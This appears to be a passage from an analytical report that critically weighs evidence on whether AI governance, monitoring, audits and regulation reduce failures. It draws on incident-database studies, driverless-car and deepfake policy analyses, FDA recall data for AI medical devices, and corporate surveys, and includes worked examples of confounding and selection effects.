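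Software developers could also act on audit results more easily than job applicants can. A developer who read that Microsoft's service made far fewer errors than IBM's could switch to Microsoft. An applicant who needs work is unlikely to find an employer's impact ratio, and would rarely turn down an opening because of it. Wright's students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 web pages in their searches and often found nothing in half an hour.

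Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. It's also easier to get three large technology companies to fix one well-publicised fault than to change how thousands of employers hire. *Gender Shades* is famous partly because the companies responded. Other researchers have surely published audits that companies ignored, so it probably led to more change than a typical outside audit does.

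Still, New York's 116 audits covered tools from just 22 vendors, few enough that testing them all is manageable. As with banks, an independent tester could send every vendor's tool the same fictional applications, publish all the results and repeat the test a year later with new applications. New York can't easily compel vendors based outside the city to take part, but it could bar local employers from using untested tools. Gerchick and colleagues similarly propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before they start using a tool.

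## What incident databases show about rules and monitoring

Outside testers can repeat the same test on a handful of facial-analysis services, but nobody does this for most AI products. Researchers studying rules across many industries therefore tend to use incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also listed 5,312 "hazards", or events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

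Two studies from the spring of 2026 used the AIID to examine governance. One graded past failures against EU and US requirements and found that few showed any sign of monitoring. The other compared incident levels before and after new policies and other events, and found few clear changes. Neither is good evidence on whether rules or monitoring reduce incidents.

### Grading 480 failures

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, narrowed 1,365 AIID records to 480 by keeping incidents from 2020 onwards and removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes. Software then searched each incident's press reports and database entry for signs that the company had met the requirements of three frameworks: the EU's AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Words about a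 recall or shutdown, for example, counted as evidence that the company could withdraw a system. Each incident was rated compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each provision, or marked as having too little evidence to tell.

In 370 of the 480 incidents (77.1%), the study found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires. In 57.5% of all the incidents, the company recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

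Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

| Rating | Company found the problem (24 incidents) | Outsiders found it (456 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule | 21 (87.5%) | 24 (5.3%) |
| High or moderate alignment with NIST's framework | 23 (95.8%) | 265 (58.1%) |

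Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may be the "highest-leverage available intervention". They estimate that compliance with the AI Act would rise from under 10% to over 85% if every company did as well as those 24.

That projection concerns compliance and does not estimate how many failures monitoring would prevent. All 480 incidents are failures, including the 24 that companies found themselves, so they can't show whether monitoring makes failures rarer. If a bank's monitoring catches a faulty loan model before anyone is refused a loan, the case usually won't appear in the database.

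### How the study scored monitoring

Part of the gap between 87.5% and 5.3% comes from the scoring. The researchers judged whether a company had monitored its system by looking for monitoring keywords in the reports and checking the database's information on how the incident was detected. They also used that detection information to divide the incidents into two groups, so finding its own problem both put a company in one group and earned it credit for monitoring.

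The keywords must have made some difference, because three of the 24 internally detected incidents did not get even a partial rating and 24 of the others did. If only detection had counted, all of the internally detected incidents would have received at least a partial rating, and none of the others would have. But the published figures don't show how much of the gap would remain without the overlap.

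The study's significance test (p < 0.001) doesn't solve this problem. It shows that a gap this large would be very unlikely if detection and compliance ratings were unrelated, but the scoring rule guarantees that they are related.

A fairer test would leave the detection method out of the score and have people rate each company's monitoring without knowing who found the problem. The NIST comparison comes closer because its rating also covers recalls, disclosure and accountability, but it still includes monitoring. Its gap is much smaller. When a company finds its own fault, the public account probably also comes from the company, which has an incentive to describe its response favorably.

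### What press reports leave out

A news report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice will rarely mention whether its developer reviewed a sample of conversations every week. In this study, that omission could lead to a rating of non-compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule. The researchers handled missing information differently for the GDPR, rating 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents "insufficient evidence". If they had done the same for the monitoring rule, most of the 370 non-compliant incidents would presumably have received that rating too.

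Relying on keywords also gives some odd results. The study reports that 92.7% of incidents lacked a response plan, a figure based on words about remediation and correction. But in more than half of the incidents, companies responded by withdrawing the faulty product. Some may have done so without a plan, but press reports are poor evidence of whether a company had one.

Evidence of a data-protection impact assessment appeared in 0.4% of incidents, while 28% of the large companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data reported some kind of AI impact assessment. The figures cover different companies and documents, but such a wide gap suggests that reporters seldom mention these assessments.

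Reporters are more likely to cover what happens after a failure. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, used one news article for each, and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. Depending on the database, between 37% and 42% of the labels fell into four groups that an earlier list of safety measures had left out: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. They warn that a reported response may be only a promise, and that their data don't show whether anyone carried it out or whether it worked. A press report can therefore make a company's governance look better than it is, as well as worse.

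Companies hold much fuller records than public databases do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers can collect detailed data on their own systems. It also describes a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, under which developers would send authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis. Researchers could use a few hundred such reports to study how often better monitoring would have caught the fault in time, if authorities let them read the reports.

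Sidhu and colleagues describe early attempts to identify the causes of incidents from public reports, including one that used language models to suggest chains of causes. But a model can't recover a cause that nobody wrote down. Sidhu and colleagues also stress that collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk by itself.

### Rules that did not apply yet

None of the 480 companies can have broken the AI Act's monitoring rule, because it didn't yet apply to anyone when the study appeared in May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the rule covers only providers of high-risk systems, whose main duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. The researchers rated all 480 incidents against the rule, although many probably involved systems that aren't high-risk or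 weren't offered in the EU. NIST's 2023 framework didn't exist when the earliest incidents happened.

It is still reasonable to ask how many companies would have met a rule if it had applied to them. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their ratings don't replace a legal judgement, and they distinguish missing evidence from proven violations. They also conclude that binding rules with penalties seem to work better than voluntary ones, but their figures don't support this. The voluntary NIST framework got much higher ratings than the AI Act, whose monitoring rule wasn't binding on anyone at the time.

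The paper also gives several caveats about the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves. The group is small, and companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways. The AIID probably misses many problems that companies catch and fix quietly, so the ones it includes may come from unusually well-governed companies. The paper cautions against treating the gap as a causal effect and calls for a larger sample, a matched design and a check of the software's ratings against experts' judgements. These points are sensible, but the paper doesn't mention that its monitoring score uses the detection method.

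### Adding systems that did not fail

Comparing incidents that companies found with similar incidents that outsiders found would still cover only failures. To learn whether monitoring prevents failures, researchers also need data on similar systems that didn't fail. Medical researchers study rare diseases this way, using case-control studies to compare how often patients and healthy people were exposed to a suspected cause.

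For AI, the cases would be systems that failed and the controls would be systems of the same type, age and number of users that did not. Researchers would find out which ones the company was monitoring beforehand and calculate:

odds ratio = (failed, monitored ÷ failed, not monitored) ÷ (did not fail, monitored ÷ did not fail, not monitored)

When failures are rare, this is close to the failure rate with monitoring divided by the failure rate without it. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that monitored systems failed about half as often.

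In the 480-incident study, 45 incidents (9.4%) got at least a partial rating for monitoring. Even if that figure accurately measured how many failed systems had monitoring, interpreting it would require knowing how common monitoring was among systems that didn't fail.

| Controls with monitoring | Odds ratio | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.3 | Monitored systems fail more often, or more of their failures become public |
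| 9.4% | 1.0 | Monitoring makes no difference |
| 30% | 0.24 | Monitored systems fail about a quarter as often |

The finding that 90.6% of failed systems showed no monitoring is compatible with all three rows.

If 30% of the systems that hadn't failed were monitored, and monitoring halved the odds of failure, a study like this would need only about 180 failures and 180 systems that hadn't failed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The AIID already has more than enough failures. It lacks information about the systems that hadn't failed, because newspapers don't report on the monitoring of a loan model that works. Someone would have to ask the companies for that information, or a regulator with access to their records would have to do the study.

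Companies often add monitoring after something goes wrong, so a researcher who asked about it a year later could conclude that monitored systems fail more. Abraham and colleagues suggest that incident reports should record governance details, such as whether anyone audited the system before release. For comparison, a regulator could ask the same questions of a random sample of companies whose systems had not failed.

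Because monitored companies notice more of their own failures, researchers would also need a way to find failures that doesn't depend on monitoring.

### Before and after events in driverless cars

Abraham and colleagues listed 17 events that might have affected driverless cars: eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three launches or similar milestones. They compared the AIID's monthly incident counts in the six months before and after each event. No change was statistically significant after they corrected for making 17 comparisons.

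The changes also often went in an unexpected direction, and six of the 17 events had the expected result. The researchers expected eight events to reduce incidents, but incidents fell after three and rose after four. They expected the other nine to increase incidents, but incidents rose after three and fell after four.

The study had little chance of detecting even a very effective policy, so this result doesn't show that the policies failed. The AIID recorded about 0.6 driverless-car incidents a month, and none in 57% of months. A policy that prevented every incident for half a year would typically mean about four fewer incidents in the database, and a change that small probably wouldn't be significant after the correction.

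Several events were also too close together to separate. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and Uber stopped testing within nine days. Because both events happened in the same month, they get the same result, a drop of 0.68 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical variation in the monthly numbers, here a little under one incident.) The crash appears to have reduced incidents because the same six months include Uber's response.

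US regulators published a policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, and incidents then fell by 1.17 standard deviations. But a fatal Tesla crash that May fell within the six-month baseline, so some of the decline may just be a return to normal after a burst of attention. Incidents rose by 1.97 standard deviations after the regulators issued a second version a year later. Either result is easy to explain after the fact, so neither is strong evidence of the policy's effect.

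### The Cruise suspension

One useful check on a method is to try it on an event whose effect is already known. Cruise's suspension in October 2023 almost eliminated its collisions in California's official records. An algorithm that looks for sudden changes in a series found one at the time of the suspension when run on Cruise's share of the state's 793 collision reports.

The AIID data, which are based on media reports, show a rise of 0.37 standard deviations, or roughly two extra incidents over six months, after one company shut down its robotaxi service. They show a rise of the same size after Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco in March 2022.

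The AIID series covers every company and several jurisdictions, so it wouldn't be expected to fall as sharply as Cruise's own collisions. Two incidents could also be chance. But taking a whole fleet off the road is about as strong as a safety measure can get, and this method didn't detect its effect. A new documentation requirement would probably have a much smaller effect, so a flat or rising AIID count afterward is very weak evidence that the requirement failed.

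### Before and after events in deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio of people. They give researchers more incidents to work with, 296 between March 2017 and September 2025, but there is no equivalent of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They built a model that predicts monthly incidents from this estimate, from Google searches for "deepfake" and from the trend over time. Their measure of risk is the gap between the incidents in the database and the model's prediction:

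excess risk = log(recorded incidents ÷ predicted incidents)

The adjustment is reasonable, but it can hide a policy's effect. If a policy made deepfake tools less popular, the predicted number would fall along with the recorded one, and the score might barely change.

The researchers compared this score in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, platform rules and other initiatives. These are the results they give in detail, in standard deviations:

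| Event | Before | After | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes, September 2019 | −0.54 | −1.08 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection challenge, December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake laws, January 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update, August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
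| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Two of these changes are statistically significant: a fall after TikTok updated its policy and a rise after Facebook launched a contest to build better deepfake detectors. If none of the 22 events had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold would be about two in three. The researchers corrected for this, so the number of tests alone is not a good reason to dismiss either result. The bigger problem is that both results are based on very few incidents.

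### Did TikTok's policy work?

In 2020 the AIID recorded an average of 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. Each three-month window around the TikTok policy would therefore typically contain less than one incident, so the fall of 1.78 standard deviations may depend on one or two events. The score also uses a logarithm, which is undefined at zero, so months without incidents need an adjustment before they can be scored. With so many such months, the choice of adjustment could have a large effect.

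The very small p-value does not make the result reliable either. With three monthly scores on each side, a p-value of 0.002 requires the scores within each window to be almost identical. That can happen when several months in a row have no incidents, because the score then depends mainly on the model's smooth prediction. The low p-value may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than precise measurement.

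The timing also makes it hard to attribute the drop to TikTok's policy. In a more detailed breakdown of the same series, Abraham and colleagues identify a low-risk period from July 2020 to September 2021, which they label "COVID-era suppression" and which begins a month before the policy. The paper therefore gives two explanations for roughly the same drop, and the data aren't enough to separate them. The score also covers deepfakes everywhere, but the policy applied to only one platform.

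The rise after Facebook's contest is just as hard to interpret. The researchers suggest it reflects "heightened adversarial discovery", but California's new laws and Facebook's own ban on deepfakes took effect the following month. When they grouped the events of early 2020 together and compared the six months before and after, they found a significant rise in risk of 1.00 standard deviation. They think an existing upward trend is a more likely explanation than early laws and platform bans making deepfakes worse, and they're probably right.

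A trend can easily produce a result like that. If the score rises by 0.1 a month for unrelated reasons, the average for the six months after any event will be 0.6 higher than the average for the six months before, even if the event had no effect. Shorter windows reduce the problem but leave fewer incidents to compare. To separate a policy's effect from a trend, researchers would need a comparison series, such as incidents on similar platforms that didn't change their rules.

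### A law without duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but nobody had to change anything that day. The first bans took effect six months later. The Commission says the transparency rules, which include telling people about deepfakes, start in August 2026. The deepfake data end in September 2025, so the study could have picked up companies preparing early but couldn't test the rules themselves.

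Other events on the list imposed no duties. The EU's first proposal for the AI Act in 2021 was a draft, and the Bletchley Declaration was a joint statement by governments, so either was unlikely to reduce deepfakes within three months.

The apparent effect of the first bans, in February 2025, also depends heavily on the measure. The researchers' detailed breakdown happens to start a new period that month. Compared with the previous two years, recorded deepfake incidents roughly doubled, from 6.7 to 13.2 a month, while the risk score fell from +0.69 to +0.05 because deepfake tools had become much more popular. Neither change is strong evidence that the bans backfired or worked, because they did not yet cover apps that make fake nude images, which lawmakers added in 2026.

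### Can regulators reach the operator?

Abraham and colleagues argue that measures work when regulators can reach an identifiable operator. A few companies run driverless cars, under government permits, so officials know whom to contact. Deepfake tools spread through open-source projects that people had copied thousands of times, and nobody can recall software from anonymous users. They therefore expect policies to work when they target chokepoints such as platforms and cloud providers, and they think broad laws and international declarations will do little.

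The before-and-after tests provide little support for this argument. It is plausible, and it would explain why a company can ground a robotaxi fleet overnight when no one can do the same to a face-swapping program. But none of the 17 driverless-car events had a significant effect, even though every driverless fleet had an operator that regulators could reach. For deepfakes, the argument depends heavily on TikTok's policy in August 2020. Of the seven platform policies among the 22 events, it is the only one after which the paper describes a significant fall in risk. Risk rose after Facebook banned deepfakes in January 2020, although Facebook was just as easy to identify as TikTok.

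The two fields also differ in other ways. A car crash usually leaves witnesses and a damaged vehicle, while a deepfake may circulate for months before anyone recognises it. Many of the driverless-car events directly affected particular companies, whereas several of the deepfake events were general statements of principle. A comparison of only two fields can't show which difference matters most.

The Cruise suspension is better evidence for the argument, but Cruise's collisions fell because its cars were off the road, which doesn't show that they became safer per mile. People who would have taken a Cruise robotaxi presumably travelled in other cars, some of which also crashed. The case shows that a reachable operator can quickly stop a dangerous product. Most compliance frameworks try to make a product safer while people keep using it, which is harder.

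The EU's new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images offers a more direct test. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which introduced the ban, providers that keep control of a system, for example through a website, could follow up and report misuse. For other providers, what counts as a reasonable fix depends partly on how they released the system, including whether it is open source. If Abraham and colleagues are right, misuse should fall for hosted apps and change much less for tools that people run on their own computers.

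Researchers would have to count cases from hosted apps and downloadable tools together, because users may switch from one to the other. Suppose each causes 100 known cases a year before the ban, and afterwards hosted apps cause 60 and downloadable tools 110. If the 10 extra cases came from people who switched to downloadable tools, the ban prevented 30 cases. Comparing the two groups would give 50, because it assumes that cases from hosted apps would also have risen by 10 without the ban. The ban is already in force, so the "before" figures will have to come from existing data.

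## Recalls of AI medical devices

Incident databases leave out the systems that work, but US records of medical devices include them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the roughly 1,600 AI devices it has authorised (Mesko 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*), along with summaries of the evidence behind its decisions and a database of recalls. Researchers can use these to check whether each device's maker reported any clinical testing and whether the device was later recalled. Several teams have done this since 2025 and found more recalls among devices without reported testing, though it is much less clear that the missing tests caused the recalls.

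### Clearance by resemblance

The FDA sorts devices by risk, from tongue depressors (class I) through powered wheelchairs (class II) to implanted pacemakers (class III). Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. Most AI devices are class II and take a quicker route called 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that 668 of the 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023 took the 510(k) route. Another 20 took a route for new kinds of lower-risk device, and only three went through premarket approval.

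Under 510(k), a company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. For example, a company with software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans would name an earlier product that does the same job, explain the differences and submit performance data, which the FDA says can come from bench, animal or clinical tests. The company might run its software on 300 stored scans and never try it in a working hospital. The median sample size was 300 among the devices that reported one.

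The predicate may itself have reached the market because it resembled an even older device, so a gap in the evidence can carry over from one product to the next. Lin and colleagues note that about a third of AI devices on this route descend from devices without AI. Prospective trials are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

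### What counts as a recall

A company can recall a product by removing it or by correcting it where it is. The FDA's examples of corrections include repairing an MRI scanner on site and adding a warning to a label. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, and the FDA has rarely had to order one.

The FDA grades each recall by severity. Class I is the most serious grade for a recall, although it is the lowest-risk class for a device. A class I recall involves a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, while a class II recall generally involves temporary or reversible harm. Manufacturers began between 736 and 865 device recalls a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026).

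### Sixty recalled devices

In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list to its recall database (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), often more than once, for 182 recalls in total. Of these, 109 were for wrong diagnoses or measurements, 44 for delays or loss of function, and 27 for physical or biochemical hazards.

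Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference is probably because many AI devices are new. More than 80% of those authorised by July 2025 were authorised in the previous five years, according to *PROACTIVE-AI* (Oliveira Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026), and a device that has been on sale for ten months can only have had an early recall. But recalls do seem to be concentrated in the first year, even after allowing for different lengths of follow-up. Using a method that does this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. That means about 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, compared with 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

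The paper sorted devices by the clinical validation reported in their FDA summaries: none, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, the estimated odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For devices made by publicly traded companies, the odds were 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units.

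Among the 60 recalled devices in the paper, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. These averages leave out devices that were never recalled, so they don't show how likely an untested device is to be recalled. A single product with many recalls can also raise an average a lot. In the sample that Lin and colleagues studied, one device had 27 recalls, and leaving it out lowers the average from 2.8 to 2.2.

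The adjustment for clearance period was also coarse, because it only separated devices cleared in 2020–2024 from older ones. A device cleared in early 2020 had almost five years to fail, while one cleared in mid-2024 had a few months. Newer devices also tend to have more reported evidence. Lin and colleagues found clinical outcomes in the summaries of 11.0% of devices cleared since 2021, compared with 1.1% of earlier ones. Tested devices may therefore have had fewer recalls partly because they were cleared more recently.

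A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A second team has since found a similar pattern in the raw data.

### A weaker link in the second study

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Nearly all of them were probably also in the earlier study, so the paper does not independently confirm that study's findings.

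| Type of device | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Companies recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. But the gap in recall rates between devices with hardware and software-only devices is almost twice as large, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for low battery life, lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and a probe handle that could crack, which a clinical test of the algorithm would not have caught. Software problems still accounted for 75% of the recalls in their sample, including scans sent to the wrong patient's file and wrong doses.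 Many of these look like ordinary programming faults rather than errors by a trained model.

When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and more than 20 other characteristics, the link between testing and recalls became much weaker. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Devices with missing information on studies had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference. They describe this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

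The adjusted figure could also be too low. The model shrinks weak associations towards zero to limit false positives, because it has many variables and only 43 recalled devices. It also adjusts for safety problems reported after launch. Poor testing can miss a fault that users later report, leading the company to recall the device. In such cases, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect of poor testing.

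Oliveira Grasel and colleagues trained a model to separate recalled devices from others, and it scored 0.961 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of patients in clinical trials was its most influential input. This isn't strong support for testing, because the model may have learned to recognise which dataset a record came from. The recalled devices came from Lee's dataset and the others from a separate one with different columns. The researchers then used a language model to fill in missing entries, mostly for the recalled devices.

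### How use alone could produce the gap

A fault is more likely to come to light in a device that analyses more scans. Suppose that 1,000 devices with a clinical study and 1,000 without one are equally safe, that a fault leading to a recall comes to light once in every 2.5 million scans, and that hospitals use the devices without a study three times as much as those with one.

| | No clinical study | Clinical study |
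|---|---|---|
| Devices | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scans per device | 195,000 | 65,000 |
| Total scans | 195 million | 65 million |
| Recalls (no more than one per device) | 78 | 26 |
| Share of devices recalled | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| Recalls per million scans | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The shares match those in the real data, even though testing makes no difference here. Neither recall study adjusted for how much the devices were used. If hospitals prefer tested devices and use them more, the raw comparison would understate the benefit of testing.

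How widely devices are used may also explain much of the difference in recalls between public and private companies. A large scanner manufacturer probably has more machines in hospitals than a small one, and more staff to investigate complaints about them. Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that investors press public companies to launch too quickly.

### Recalls as a measure of failure

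Because of the detection effect, a recall can reflect good monitoring as well as a bad product. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, studied 193 devices that had gone through premarket approval, which aren't specifically AI products. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that serious recalls affected 40.0% of devices for which the FDA had required a further study after approval and 22.6% of the rest. The FDA probably required these studies for devices it was already worried about, and the studies may have revealed faults, but they surely didn't cause them.

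Some harmful products are never recalled. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), who studied the risk of recall among medical devices cleared or approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, give the example of Essure, a sterilisation device that its maker withdrew without a formal recall. The class of a recall is also an imperfect guide to harm. A class II recall of a metal hip implant involved far more damage to public health than a class I recall of a surgical stapler cleared in the same year.

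Lee and colleagues also could not count faults that companies fixed through software updates without calling them recalls. When an algorithm misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and then nobody files a report. Lin and colleagues found reports of adverse events for only 36 of 691 devices. Reporting is poor across the device industry and may be getting worse. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found late and incomplete reports from manufacturers and an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

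### Passing the gate and passing a test

The FDA had already cleared every device in the AI recall studies. The studies can't show whether clearance makes devices safer, because they include no devices that reached patients without it. They compare products that all complied with the rules but had undergone different amounts of clinical testing. If the link between testing and recalls is causal, it supports requiring a particular test but provides little evidence about the value of compliance in general. For a bank with a loan model, the equivalent would be requiring a comparison of refusal rates by age rather than a certificate for its management system.

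Comparing recall rates between a strict review route and a lenient one doesn't isolate the effect of stricter review, because the FDA sends the riskiest devices through the strict route and watches them more closely afterwards. Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices of all kinds that entered the US market between 2008 and 2017. Devices with premarket approval, the stricter route, had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices at any given time, and 7.3 times the risk of a class I recall.

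Some evidence suggests that the quality of testing matters among devices that took the strict route. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no controls, 12.4% of those with controls from another time, and 6.3% of those with a control group treated at the same time. But only 20 devices had a class I recall, and most of the other characteristics that Mooghali and colleagues examined showed no significant link with recalls. The main studies typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval, so even a well-designed trial could have ended before the fault appeared.

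A better-controlled study of AI would compare software-only devices that do the same job, but there are too few of them. If clinical testing cut the share recalled from 2.8% to 1.4%, researchers would need about 1,640 devices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than all the AI devices the FDA has authorised so far, including those with hardware. There is even less data on generative AI, which powered only two of the 691 devices in Lin's sample. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before launch and monitor them afterwards.

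Lee and colleagues propose either prospective testing before launch or clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. If the FDA introduced expiring clearances for some types of device before others, researchers could compare the two groups. To allow for the detection effect, they would need to count diagnostic errors as well as recalls.

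## What company surveys show

Researchers can check public recall records for AI medical devices, but for most other AI products, the claim that governance reduces failures rests on surveys in which executives describe their own companies. Accounting firms and software companies pay for most of these surveys, and many of these businesses sell help with AI governance.

### The 30% figure

In mid-2025, the accounting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives who had some responsibility for AI. They worked in 21 countries, for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue (EY, *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*, 2025). EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies with a defined set of principles for responsible AI had experienced 30% fewer risks than companies without one.

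EY has a commercial interest in this result, because its *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises help with AI accountability, including evidence, controls and human oversight. The figure may still be right, but EY had a reason to look for benefits of governance and to publicise any it found. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, then presented the correlation as causal, writing that governance and responsible AI practices "offer enterprises a buffer against risks".

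A "risk" in this survey is a type of problem that an executive said had hurt the company, so the 30% is a difference in the number of types of problem, not the number of incidents. A bank whose loan model wrongly refused one pensioner could report the same single risk, biased outputs, as a bank whose model wrongly refused a thousand. The most common risk, at 57%, was failing to comply with AI regulations. Companies that work on compliance should break fewer rules, which may explain part of the 30%. The second most common, at 55%, was harm to the company's sustainability goals, which an AI system can cause by using a lot of electricity even when it works correctly.

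EY also compared companies by how much they had lost to AI risks. Those that had lost more than $10 million reported having an average of 4.5 of 10 correct controls in place, while those that had lost $1 million or less reported 6.4. We would expect this difference if controls prevent losses, but a big loss also shows a company which controls it was missing. Two companies with identical controls could therefore answer differently if one had just spent months investigating a $12 million mistake and the other still believed its controls worked.

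The survey relied on executives to say what controls their companies had, and they may not have been good judges of those controls either. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. The share was 11% among chief risk officers and 6% among chief executives.

### How selection alone could produce the gap

Suppose there are 1,000 companies, some well run and some badly run. The well-run ones have two types of AI problem each and the badly run ones have five. Written principles make no difference to either kind of company, but well-run companies are more likely to write them.

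| | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies (2 problems each) | 680 | 100 |
| Badly run companies (5 problems each) | 120 | 100 |
| Total problems | 1,960 | 700 |
| Problems per company | 2.45 | 3.5 |

Companies with principles average 2.45 problems each, 30% fewer than the 3.5 at companies without them. Yet if the other 200 companies all adopted principles, the total number of problems would stay at 2,660. A researcher who could tell the two kinds of company apart would find, within each kind, no difference between companies with principles and those without. EY mentions no adjustment for company size, industry, extent of AI use or management quality in its account of the survey.

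Governance may still explain part of the real gap. The example only shows that selection could explain all of it without very extreme assumptions.

Companies with strong governance also differ from those with weak governance in many other ways. Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026) describes a survey of 950 senior business leaders conducted in February and March 2026. Among companies that had fully integrated AI into their business, 74% were very confident that they could pass an independent governance audit within 90 days, compared with 7% of those still running pilots. The fully integrated companies were also far more likely to report revenue growth from AI (58% against 15%).

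Grant Thornton, which sells advisory services, credits governance for the difference between the two groups. It describes them as "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey". But it surveyed different companies at one time and didn't follow any of them from one stage to the next. Companies that have fully integrated AI probably also have more money, more engineers and more years of experience with it. Grant Thornton warns in a disclaimer that correlations in the survey "should not be interpreted as evidence of causation".

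*AI in Motion* (2026), an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 1,006 executives, reports that AI irregularities cost 29% less at organisations with the kind of governance it recommends. Those organisations were also 13 times more likely to be scaling up their use of AI, so governance was not the only difference between them and the others.

### One person answers both questions

In most of these surveys, a single executive reports both the governance and the problems for each company. An executive who thinks well of the company may report clear principles and few failures, while a frustrated one may report the opposite. Across hundreds of companies, these differences in mood would make good governance appear to go with fewer failures.

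Executives also overstate how much governance their companies have. Schellman, which sells AI governance audits, found that 74% of enterprises said they were ready for an audit but only 27% were, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*.

Such overstatement can make a real benefit look smaller. Suppose that proper governance cuts a company's failures from 10 a year to 5, and that 74 companies in 100 claim to have it but only 27 of those 74 do. The 74 will average (27 × 5 + 47 × 10) ÷ 74 ≈ 8.2 failures, and the other 26 will average 10. Comparing the two groups would suggest that governance cuts failures by only 18%, when it actually halves them.

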